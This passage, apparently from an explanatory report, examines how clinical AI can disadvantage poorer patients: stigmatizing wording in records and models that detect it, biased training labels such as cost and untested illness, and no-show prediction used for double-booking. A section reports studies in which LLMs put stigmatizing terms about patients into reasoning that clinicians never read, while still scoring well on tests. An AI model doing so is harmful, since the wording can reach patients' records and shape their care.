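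The labeling rules treated a sentence that acknowledged a barrier as non-stigmatizing, so the label for "noncompliant" can depend on whether the patient's reason falls within the short window of text given to the classifier. Pilot work suggested that ten words were enough in the vast majority of cases. But if a doctor explains the cost of insulin three sentences after writing "noncompliant", the window leaves out that explanation.

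Labeling thousands of passages is expensive, and *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* tested whether a good prompt could replace most of that work. The researchers used Harrigian's 5,043 labeled passages. In their generic prompt, they asked only whether the text conveyed stigmatization. In their guided prompt, they described five kinds of stigmatizing language and named the keyword to judge.

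| Method | Labeled examples | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, average of five LLMs | 0 | 0.746 | 69.4% |
| Guided prompt, best LLM | 0 | 0.858 | 83.5% |
| Guided prompt with examples, best LLM | 32 | 0.901 | 87.7% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 3,543 | 0.931 | 94.5% |

The generic prompt was hardly worth using, since a program that flagged every passage would have been right about 64 percent of the time, the share of passages that were stigmatizing. The guided prompt with 32 examples did far better. Its F1 was close to that of the fine-tuned model, but it misclassified more than twice as many passages. The researchers prompted only small models that they could run themselves, because the data agreement barred them from sending the notes to outside companies. Larger models would probably narrow the gap.

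The prompted models detected stigmatizing passages more evenly across patient groups than the fine-tuned models did. The share of passages that fine-tuned models detected differed by up to 5.1 percentage points between sexes, 10.8 between age groups and 6.4 between racial groups. For prompted models, no gap exceeded 1.5 points. One likely explanation is that fine-tuning fits a model to the groups that dominate the training data, while a prompted model learns little from that data.

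The result for race is shaky, however, because only 69 of the stigmatizing passages concerned Asian patients. A typical test set held about 14 of these, so a single mistake would shift the detection rate by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also did not compare patients by income or insurance, so the result may not extend to poorer patients.

Fine-tuning also did best in Sethi, Caskey and colleagues' *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026). They used more than 77,000 intensive care notes to compare keyword search, prompting a small LLM and fine-tuning the same LLM. The fine-tuned model was 97.2 percent accurate, and 97.9 percent accurate on notes from a different health system. It transferred better than the extractors of social factors, perhaps because the study focused on addiction, where a few recognisable terms carry much of the stigma.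 The LLMs also found stigmatizing passages that the annotation had missed.

Stigmatizing language is harder for models to detect accurately in long notes about very sick patients. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two small LLMs on 3,643 hospital notes. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026), the models' most common error was labeling neutral descriptions of complex illness as judgmental.

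These false alarms matter more in a hospital than in a test. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of stigmatizing passages and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. On data like Harrigian's, about 94 percent of its flags would be correct. If only 5 percent of the passages were stigmatizing, about two-thirds of its flags would be false. Doctors would soon ignore the flags, or might leave relevant facts out of their notes to avoid them.

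### What models leave out and what they add

Summaries raise the same problem as extraction, but there is no fixed list of categories to check them against. Take this summary of the note that gives Mr. Ellis's reasons:

> Type 2 diabetes, HbA1c 9.6%. Non-adherent to insulin. Two missed visits this spring.

The summary is accurate, so a check for invented facts would pass it, but it leaves out both reasons. A model told to be brief, like a busy doctor, can easily omit them.

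*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information in a sample of 100 emergency visits. The omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint, and the history is where a doctor would usually mention money or work. Most of the errors had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 out of 7. Like the error rates for AI scribes, these figures do not count lost reasons separately, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so 47 percent is at best a rough guide to the risk.

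It would be fairly easy to test directly how often a model's summary reports a missed dose or visit but leaves out the reason. Researchers could collect notes that give the reason, have a model summarise them, and count these omissions. An overall omission rate would not be enough, because a summary that leaves out both Mr. Ellis's missed visits and his shift changes would score worse than one that leaves out only the shift changes, even though it does him less harm.

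Models can also add stigmatizing language that isn't in the notes. In an August 2026 preprint, Yang, Gu and colleagues examined the reasoning that LLMs write before they answer. They ran 107 models on 35 clinical tasks and scanned the reasoning with a detector that psychiatrists had validated, according to Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026). Stigmatizing terms appeared in 84 percent of the 3,745 combinations of model and task.

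That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single term is presumably enough for a combination of model and task to count, and a task can involve hundreds of notes. The average rates were much lower, at 2.35 percent for models designed to reason at length and 1.70 percent for the others. Medical models did not do significantly better than general ones. Some of the terms must also have come from the notes, since a model that discusses a "noncompliant" patient may only be quoting the doctor. More worryingly, the models amplified the stigma in the original notes in about a fifth of the combinations.

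Models with higher rates of stigmatizing language also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.304. This correlation can't show that biased language makes clinical reasoning worse, which is how Yesil Science interprets it. Weaker models may be worse both at the task and at avoiding stigmatizing language, or notes about addiction and mental illness may be both harder to interpret and more likely to contain such terms. Instructions in the prompt cut the rate of stigmatizing language by up to 92 percent without hurting performance, which suggests that the models don't need these words to do the task.

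An opinion piece on Doximity, a network for doctors, cites a study that found a much higher rate, with stigmatizing language in 35 percent of the answers that 14 LLMs gave to 60 clinical questions. The choice of questions and the definition of stigma probably explain much of the difference, as they do for notes written by people.

Clinicians may never read a model's reasoning, so stigma there could go unnoticed. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, argue that the usual multiple-choice tests miss it because they don't examine the reasoning. A model might describe Mr. Ellis as unmotivated in its reasoning, then choose the right treatment and get full marks on a test that scores only the choice. If the same model then drafts his referral letter, the description could end up in his record.

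## How a model trained on records learns to disadvantage poorer patients

Anything clinicians or software write about Mr. Ellis can later become training data for another model. That model learns to reproduce the labels in past records, and hardship has already affected those labels, because people who are short of money or time get less care and fewer tests. The model can therefore treat poorer patients worse without anyone programming it to. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and the EU's AI Act, names underdiagnosis and barriers to access as sources of bias in medical data.

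### Cost as a measure of need

Hospitals that want to give extra help to their sickest patients have to choose how to measure sickness in their data. Many have used the cost of a patient's care, which every insurance claim records.

> Illness → barriers to care → less care → lower costs → lower score

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year. Hospitals used them to choose patients for care management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified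 for the program automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all of them insured. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so a developer who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

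Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of their care came late. Obermeyer and colleagues describe two likely causes. Poverty can keep even insured people from getting care, because they lack transport or are busy with jobs and child care. Race can also reduce care directly, through discrimination or mistrust of doctors.

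The study measured a gap between races, so it is only indirect evidence of a gap between richer and poorer patients. But the same mechanism would affect Mr. Ellis. His insurer pays less when he rations his insulin or misses a visit. A model that uses cost to measure health would therefore rate him as healthier, at least until a hospital stay raised his costs.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label, and examined the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

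| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models trained on them perform similarly by the usual measures. But the choice of label nearly doubles the Black share of the top group. Even a hospital that cares mostly about money has reason not to use total costs as the label, because these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies and can increase spending on primary care.

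Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9 percent if doctors had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent.

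### Illness that nobody records

Replacing cost with a diagnosis helps, but a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

> Hardship → missed visit → no test → label "healthy" → lower score

A hypothetical hospital serves two groups of 1,000 patients, and 20 percent of each group has the same illness. Doctors record the illness only in patients who attend. In the first group 90 percent attend, and in the second, where more people have jobs like Mr. Ellis's, 60 percent do. The hospital gives extra care to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15 percent.

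| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 200 |
| Attendance | 90% | 60% |
| Ill patients with a recorded diagnosis | 180 | 120 |
| Ill patients labeled healthy | 20 | 80 |
| Risk the model learns | 18% | 12% |
| Patients who get extra care | All | None |

The model fits its labels perfectly and is perfectly calibrated against them in both groups. It still assigns extra care to everyone in the first group and no one in the second, although the true risk is above the threshold in both.

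The general relation is:

> recorded risk = true risk × probability that an ill patient attends

The example uses each group's overall attendance for that probability, which assumes that attendance is independent of illness within each group. In practice, attendance often depends on illness. If symptoms lead 80 percent of the ill patients in the second group to visit the clinic, the group's recorded risk is 16 percent and it qualifies. If illness makes it harder to travel and only 40 percent of them visit, the recorded risk is 8 percent. The relation also assumes that doctors diagnose every ill patient who attends and never diagnose a healthy one.

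The model must also be able to tell the two groups apart. If nothing in its input distinguishes them, it gives everyone the same score, somewhere between 12 and 18 percent, and admits both groups or neither. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) prove a similar result for ranking patients by risk. Unequal testing creates no gap in ranking accuracy if the groups have the same features and those features carry the same risk. In their simulations, a gap appeared when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, and it grew as the undertesting increased. Undertesting the lower-risk group did little damage. Poorer patients fit the more harmful case, because they tend to be sicker and also find it harder to get tested.

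Developers of models that predict sepsis or hospital infections often label untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction who get the test. But testing is often unequal. Chang and colleagues found that Black patients in the MIMIC-IV hospital database were less likely than white patients to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove that doctors undertested Black patients, because the two groups may have had different illnesses.

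A hospital can also miss an outcome that another hospital records. Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, gives the example of a patient readmitted elsewhere. If Mr. Ellis leaves one hospital and collapses at work a week later, an ambulance may take him to another. The first hospital's data will then show that he was not readmitted, and a model trained on that data will learn that patients like him do well after discharge.

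Unequal testing can cause large prediction errors. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied chronic kidney disease in UK records. The odds of getting a urine test for the disease within six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for other patients. The researchers estimated that if doctors had tested people without diabetes as often, 1.55 of them would have been diagnosed for every one that an ordinary model predicted. Their correction brought that ratio down to 1.01. The study compared people with and without diabetes, so it does not measure the effect of poverty.

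Direct comparisons by income or race have mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, describes asthma models whose error rate was 35 percent higher for the poorest quarter of children than for the rest. Relevant records were missing for 41 percent of the poorer children and 24 percent of the others. However, the test group included only 15 of the poorest children. The review also covers a model of social risk that performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models that predicted childhood obesity did slightly better for African American patients and patients on Medicaid than for patients overall.

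These favorable results are less reassuring if researchers compared the predictions only with what doctors had recorded. In the example of the two groups, that comparison would show no error. Obesity may also be an easy case, because clinics weigh children at most visits whether or not a doctor suspects a problem.

### Past decisions as the right answer

Developers can also train a model on what doctors decided, such as whom they referred, treated or turned away.

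> Hardship → missed care → doctor decides against treatment → label "not treated" → model advises against treatment

A transplant committee decides which patients with failing kidneys go on the waiting list. It has good reason to ask whether a patient will take the drugs that stop his body rejecting the organ, and it may treat missed dialysis sessions as a sign that he won't. If it turns down a man who missed sessions because his bus route closed, his record is labelled "not listed", and a model trained on many such labels learns to count missed sessions against a patient. The data can't show whether the committee was wrong about him, because nobody finds out how he would have done with a new kidney.

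The same problem could affect an LLM trained on clinical notes. It would tend to follow "non-adherent to insulin" with the plan that past doctors wrote for such patients, whether or not that plan was good.

A model can fail badly when its labels depend on earlier decisions, as a study of heart disease shows. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The label was whether doctors had put in a stent or performed bypass surgery within ten days. All the training patients had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive procedure for examining the heart's arteries.

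The researchers evaluated the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, it was only 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting death or another major heart problem within 30 days, which means the patients the models rated as higher risk tended to be safer.

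This can happen because doctors rarely catheterize someone with a normal-looking ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Normal-looking ECGs may therefore often go with disease among catheterized patients. The model is given only the ECG, so it learns to treat some normal-looking ones as dangerous. Models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG scored much better among the untested patients, at 0.68 to 0.71.

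The outcome was different for tested and untested patients, which may explain part of the drop. The study also did not compare richer and poorer patients, but the same problem could arise with poverty. Suppose doctors order an expensive scan for uninsured patients only when their symptoms are severe. Disease will then be unusually common among the uninsured patients who get the scan. A model trained only on scanned patients would overestimate the risk for uninsured people in general, while a model that counts everyone without a scan as healthy would probably underestimate it. Developers can't assume the error always runs in the same direction.

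### Wording that identifies a group

Leaving race or income out of the data does not prevent these problems if the model can work them out from the rest.

> Patient's group → wording, address or insurer → model tells groups apart → different score

The cost algorithm used insurance claims and never received patients' race. Clinical notes contain many more clues that a patient is poor than claims do. In the Mount Sinai notes, GPT-4 flagged biased wording about 2.7 times as often for Medicaid patients as for commercially insured ones. Biased wording is a weak clue alone, but a model can combine it with a mention of a shelter, a bus token or a particular clinic.

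Early research looked at word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had models fill in blanks in templates of clinical notes. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on scientific articles tended to recommend prison for violent Black patients and hospital for violent white patients. In 2022, Adam and colleagues found that models could identify patients' race from clinical notes even after explicit mentions of it were removed, although human experts could not. Today's LLMs are very different from the models of 2020, so the prison example may no longer apply. Models' ability to infer race from indirect clues is more likely to remain a problem, since stronger models are generally better at picking up faint patterns.

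Liu and colleagues then tested whether stigmatizing language affects a clinical prediction. Using notes on about 33,000 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, they trained a model from scratch to predict which patients would die during their stay. They trained one version on the original notes and another on the notes with 33 words and phrases deleted, including "noncompliant", "combative" and "drug seeking". They made this comparison for notes from the first 24 hours and for notes from the whole stay.

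| Notes | Listed words | F1, white patients | F1, Black patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Kept | 64.11% | 61.14% | 2.97 |
| First 24 hours | Deleted | 63.78% | 63.73% | 0.05 |
| Whole stay | Kept | 64.08% | 63.39% | 0.69 |
| Whole stay | Deleted | 65.91% | 66.15% | −0.24 |

Deleting the words nearly closed the gap in the first 24 hours, mostly because predictions for Black patients improved. The gap over the whole stay was already small. Deletion also lowered overall recall, from 66.7 to 64.4 percent for the whole stay and from 62.1 to 61.2 percent for the first day.

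The near-zero gap may be partly due to chance. When Liu and colleagues deleted the listed words only from notes by clinicians who shared many patients with other clinicians, the first-day F1 was 68.7 percent for Black patients and 64.0 percent for white patients. This gap is larger than the original one and in the opposite direction, though they present the result as an improvement in fairness. Such large changes in the scores for Black patients suggest that the exact size of any gap is unreliable.

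Another experiment added a sentence to every test note without changing the model. The model had originally recognized 46.3 percent of the notes about patients who died. This fell to 40.6 percent with "Pt is an African American" and barely changed with "Pt is a Caucasian". When a history of drug abuse was also added, the figures fell to 36.6 percent for African American and 41.4 percent for Caucasian. This is good evidence that the model responded to stated race, but weaker evidence about stigma, because a history of drug abuse is also a medical fact.

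The word list has the same weakness, because it includes "adherence", "compliant", "narcotics" and "refused", which can all be neutral. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who fell down some steps, lost consciousness and woke up "very combative". Deleting "combative" from the note raised the predicted risk of death from 48 to 60 percent, which was an improvement because the patient later died. But combativeness after a blow to the head can be a sign of brain injury, so in a good model the word should have raised the predicted risk.

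These words are also unlikely to have simply revealed who was Black. They appeared in 24.2 percent of notes about Black patients and 22.4 percent of notes about white patients, too small a difference to indicate a patient's race. Perhaps clinicians used the words less consistently about Black patients, which would make them a less reliable guide to how ill those patients were.

### When the output shapes the next record

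Hospitals retrain their models on newer records, and by then the old model has influenced who received care.

> Low score → no extra help → fewer visits → less recorded illness → lower score next time

Suppose the extra care for the first group in the worked example includes reminder calls and free rides, which raise its attendance from 90 to 95 percent. The second group gets no help, and its attendance falls from 60 to 50 percent. The true illness rate is still 20 percent in both groups, but the next year's recorded rates are 19 and 10 percent. The gap has grown from 6 percentage points to 9, and a model trained on the new records will underestimate the second group's need even more. Chang and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which low scores lead to less testing, but they did not measure it in a working hospital.

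The loop has limits, because untreated illness often gets worse until doctors can't miss it. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume this by setting the same testing rate for late-stage disease in both of their groups. The illness is then recorded, but only after the patient has lost the benefit of early treatment.

Good care can also cause the next model to underestimate patients' risk. If the extra help keeps patients out of hospital, they will look low-risk in the data used to train that model, and the hospital may withdraw the help that kept them well.

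Copied text can create a feedback loop even when no score is involved. Suppose an LLM summarises Mr. Ellis's chart as "non-adherent to insulin" and a doctor pastes the summary into a new note. The phrase now appears in two notes written months apart, and the next model may treat this as evidence of a lasting habit, even if Mr. Ellis has been taking his full dose since he found a cheaper insulin.

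### If non-adherence really does predict worse outcomes

Non-adherence helps predict a patient's risk, so a model that ignores it will be less accurate. If Mr. Ellis has a 30 percent risk of a hospital stay next year, a model that gives him 30 percent is correct.

An accurate score can still lead to a harmful decision. Suppose the hospital has few insulin pumps and reserves them for patients who are likely to do well. The 30 percent then counts against him. It is an accurate estimate of how he will do if he can't afford his insulin, but the hospital needs to know how he would do with a pump and insulin he could afford. Past records may contain few patients like him who had both.

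Selecting patients by risk alone can work badly, even in a program meant for high-risk patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals want to find the patients who will benefit most, which depends on how much the program would change each patient's outcome. Instead of estimating that effect, hospitals usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Suppose affordable insulin would cut Mr. Ellis's risk from 30 to 12 percent, while the program would cut the risk of a patient with advanced heart failure from 50 to 47 percent. A ranking by risk puts the heart patient first, although Mr. Ellis's risk would fall by 18 percentage points and the heart patient's by only 3.

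A model given only the word "non-adherent" will have difficulty estimating how much a patient would benefit from help such as cheaper insulin. Some patients with that word in their notes couldn't pay for the drug, some had side effects and some didn't think they needed it. Cheaper insulin would mainly help the first group, so its average benefit across all these patients could look small.

Sometimes the association does justify withholding a treatment. A transplanted kidney will probably fail if the patient can't get anti-rejection drugs, whatever the reason. If nobody can find a way to pay for the drugs, the transplant could waste a kidney that would have helped someone else. But the transplant committee should try to find the money first, and it will only know to do that if the patient's file lists cost as the obstacle.

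## Predicting missed appointments and double-booking patients

When a model gives Mr. Ellis a high risk score for missing his next visit, the clinic can phone him to ask what would help, or book a second patient into his slot.

### What a no-show model knows

A no-show model is usually a classifier trained to estimate how likely a patient is to miss each appointment. Flagel (2026) reports in *Prediction without intervention* that the statistical methods vary, but the inputs are nearly always scheduling data, demographics and clinical history. Previous no-shows and a long lead time (the gap between booking and appointment) raise the predicted risk. Distance, age and type of insurance often matter too. One commercial model also used patients' ethnicity, religion and "financial class".

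Nearly all of this evidence comes from structured fields. In *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a language model, ClinicalBERT, at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, but they gave it 20 demographic and appointment features instead of notes. Flagel's table doesn't list any no-show model as using clinical notes. Its closest example is an Australian analysis of dropout from chronic disease programs, which used patients' replies to text messages. Flagel complains that reminder systems throw away replies such as "I can't miss work again".

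If the model also received the reason for Mr. Ellis's two no-shows, the clinic could offer him a better time, but the model might just learn that warehouse workers miss more visits.

### Two patients in one slot

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes how scheduling software uses "predictive overbooking" to turn these probabilities into a timetable. An optimizer looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

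Suppose Mr. Ellis has a 60 percent chance of attending, and so does another patient. A third patient has a 90 percent chance. If patients decide independently of each other, the clinic's options for a single 30-minute slot look like this:

| Patients booked | Nobody comes | Both come |
|---|---|---|
| One at 60% | 40% | – |
| Two at 60% | 16% | 36% |
| One at 90% | 10% | – |
| Two at 90% | 1% | 81% |

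Double-booking the two less reliable patients prevents a lot of empty time and causes a clash in only 36 percent of cases, whereas double-booking two reliable patients prevents little empty time and nearly always causes a clash. The optimizer therefore puts Mr. Ellis in a shared slot and gives the third patient a slot alone.

Mr. Ellis's risk is higher than 36 percent, because if he turns up, there is a 60 percent chance that the other patient does too. If a coin toss then decides who goes first, he has a 30 percent chance of waiting half an hour. The patient with the 90 percent score has no other patient to wait for.

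The delay can also spread to the next slot. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, five patients share four slots. The two patients least likely to come share a slot, and the next least likely gets the slot right after it. One of the two reliable patients never waits, and the other waits only if all three less reliable patients come.

Long waits could then cause more no-shows. If Mr. Ellis has to be at the warehouse by noon, he may leave after a half-hour delay without seeing the doctor, and he may not bother next time. Suppose this lowers both patients' chance of attending from 60 to 50 percent. Their shared slot is now empty 25 percent of the time instead of 16, which gives the clinic a reason to double-book them more often. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) warns of this cycle with a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Rafique and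 colleagues also say that long waits can discourage patients from coming back. The mechanism is plausible, but neither source measured how many no-shows it causes.

### Who gets the shared slots

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than its other patients. Under standard predictive overbooking, Black patients waited about 30 percent longer than the others. An optimizer can produce this gap without any data on race, because it puts patients with the lowest predicted attendance in or right after double-booked slots.

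Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, compare four remedies. Schedule quality here means a low score on the optimizer's own cost function.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | – |
| Same probability for every patient | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% |
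| Protect the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |
| Protect the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

Removing postal code, marital status and employment from the model does not remove every source of racial bias, because past no-shows also differ by race. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found in *Machine learning approaches to predicting no-shows in pediatric medical appointment* that dropping race, ethnicity and language from a Boston children's clinic model did not significantly reduce its accuracy. But the strongest predictor in that model was the patient's past no-shows, so dropping race would not necessarily make its schedules fair.

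The best result in the table comes from changing the optimizer without changing the predictions. The new objective counts only the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of adding up everyone's waiting time. A schedule that gives most of the shared slots to Black patients therefore scores poorly, so the optimizer spreads those slots more evenly. Schedule quality falls by about 1 percent, and some patients who would have had a slot alone now share one.

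The two papers disagree about the version that ignores race and protects whichever individuals are expected to wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues think it largely avoids the trade-off between efficiency and fairness, while Samorani and colleagues conclude that it fails to achieve both. Samorani and colleagues seem right about racial fairness, since this version is barely fairer than removing the socioeconomic data and loses just as much efficiency. It may still suit Mr. Ellis better than the group method, because equal average waits for Black and other patients can hide large differences between people with fixed hours and people with unpredictable ones. A clinic could also apply the group method to patients with different types of insurance.

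Clinics may face legal questions whether they correct such a gap or leave it alone. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the law on using race to correct it is unclear. The Regulatory Review describes an article by Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, who argue that unintentional discrimination by health care AI may violate federal civil rights laws.

### How good the scores are

All of this assumes that a patient with a 60 percent score attends 60 percent of the time. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested the first version of Epic's model at 12 community clinics in north Texas. The clinics belong to a safety-net system, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. More than 142 health care organizations use the model. Among 92,457 patients, 23 percent missed the appointment studied.

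| Patients | AUROC | Predicted no-shows ÷ actual no-shows | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Black | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| White | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Other groups or not recorded | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.18 |

An AUROC of 0.58 is not much better than guessing, which scores 0.5. The model predicted the overall number of no-shows almost exactly, but its individual scores were too extreme. Its calibration slope was 0.41, where 1 is ideal, so if it gives one patient ten times the odds of another, their real odds differ by a factor of only about 2.6. In a clinic like these, a patient with a predicted 60 percent chance of attending would attend about 70 percent of the time. If two such patients were double-booked, both would turn up about half the time, rather than the 36 percent implied by the predictions.

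The model underestimated no-shows among Black patients by 14 percent. The effect of this error depends on how the clinic uses the score. Black patients would be double-booked less often than their actual no-show rate would imply, but they would also get fewer calls offering help. For the patients in the last row, the model overestimated no-shows by 27 percent and barely distinguished those who would come from those who would not.

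Other models scored much higher, with an AUROC of 0.97 for the Boston model and 0.96 for the best SickKids model. But the SickKids data have a serious flaw. When a patient doesn't come, the time staff logged the no-show replaces the original appointment time. The recorded no-show rate was 5.69 percent in the afternoon and 0.41 percent in the morning, and it would be surprising if families were fourteen times as likely to miss an afternoon scan. The model may partly be predicting when staff log no-shows.

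In an earlier SickKids study, *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, Taheri-Shirazi, Namdar and colleagues (2023) looked at who misses scans. Children from postal codes with higher incomes were less likely to miss them (odds ratio 0.80 for all imaging and 0.68 for MRI). No-shows were more common in areas with more single caregivers (1.36 for all imaging and 1.95 for MRI) and more people who don't speak English (1.16 and 1.51). These figures describe neighborhoods, so they can't show that a particular family was poor. Ontario's public insurance pays for hospital scans, so the price of the scan is an unlikely explanation. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues point to inflexible work, little paid time off and difficult journeys.

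Their MRI model flagged 82 percent of the missed appointments, but only 9 percent of the appointments it flagged were missed. It is therefore a poor basis for double-booking, since about nine in ten flagged families would arrive for a slot also given to another patient. False alarms would do much less harm if the hospital used the list to make phone calls.

### The case for double-booking

Missed appointments also leave doctors idle when they could be seeing patients who have waited weeks, and the clinic still has to pay its staff. *Patient No-Show Prediction*, a review, cites an estimate that no-shows cost health centers between 3 and 14 percent of their annual income. A safety-net clinic that loses this much may have to cut its hours, which would hurt the patients critics of double-booking want to protect.

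Filling empty slots could even reduce no-shows. Long waits between booking and appointment make patients more likely to miss the visit, and a clinic that fills its slots can see patients sooner.

Clinics can also limit the harm from double-booking by restricting when and how often they do it. In *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, Hathaway, Yanamala and colleagues (2025) proposed that children's clinics in West Virginia double-book at most twice in a four-hour session, and only near the middle. If a new patient had waited more than three months for a long appointment, the clinic could double-book that slot with a follow-up visit.

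A trial at an American endoscopy clinic used a fairer arrangement. Staff offered patients a "fast track" appointment within two weeks (the usual wait was more than 30 days) if they accepted a half-day window instead of a fixed time. The risk of a long wait on the day fell on people who had chosen it rather than on those with a poor attendance record. Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues report in *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* that African American patients were about twice as likely as white patients to take up the offer. The clinic ran about half an hour longer on fast-track days.

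The evidence that double-booking improves attendance is very weak. Oikonomidi and colleagues found three controlled studies of it, with different outcomes and serious flaws, and rated the effect as uncertain. This may not matter much to clinics, because they double-book mainly to fill the doctor's time.

### Using the score to offer help

The evidence is better for contacting the patients with the highest risk scores. In the trials that Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed, phone calls reduced no-shows by a median of 39 percent and an extra text message reduced them by about 9 percent. At one cancer clinic, trained navigators called the highest-risk fifth of patients and helped them with whatever was keeping them from attending, and no-shows fell by 45 percent.

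Reducing no-shows doesn't always increase attendance. In one trial at an American primary care practice, phone calls cut no-shows from 29.2 to 22.8 percent but probably did not increase attendance, presumably because some patients cancelled instead. A cancellation gives the clinic time to fill the slot, but Mr. Ellis would still go without treatment for his diabetes.

The benefits may also not reach poorer patients. The navigators had a statistically significant effect among patients with Medicare or commercial insurance, but not among those who had Medicaid or paid for their own care. Those subgroups may have been too small for an effect to be detected.

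The most encouraging result for disadvantaged patients comes from MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland. Schedulers called a random selection of patients with at least a 15 percent predicted risk of missing their appointment and offered transport or a telehealth visit to those who had trouble attending. The no-show rate was 33 percent with the calls and 36 percent without them. Among Black patients, it was 36 percent with the calls and 42 percent without them, according to Flagel. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) announced a "36% reduction" for Black patients, apparently because the no-show rate was mistaken for the reduction. The actual relative reduction was about 14 percent, which is still worthwhile. The calls also reminded patients of their appointments, so the trial can't show how much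 the rides and telehealth contributed.

Other hospitals have had less success. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, randomly assigned high-risk MRI patients in Zurich to a reminder call or no call. The no-show rates were 21.9 and 22.0 percent. Staff reached only 58 percent of the patients they called and offered a reminder rather than practical help. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, studied an English hospital trust where staff could offer transport or an interpreter. Many staff struggled to fit the calls into their work. No-shows fell significantly in three of nine services in the first phase, all of which were also trying other ways to reduce them.

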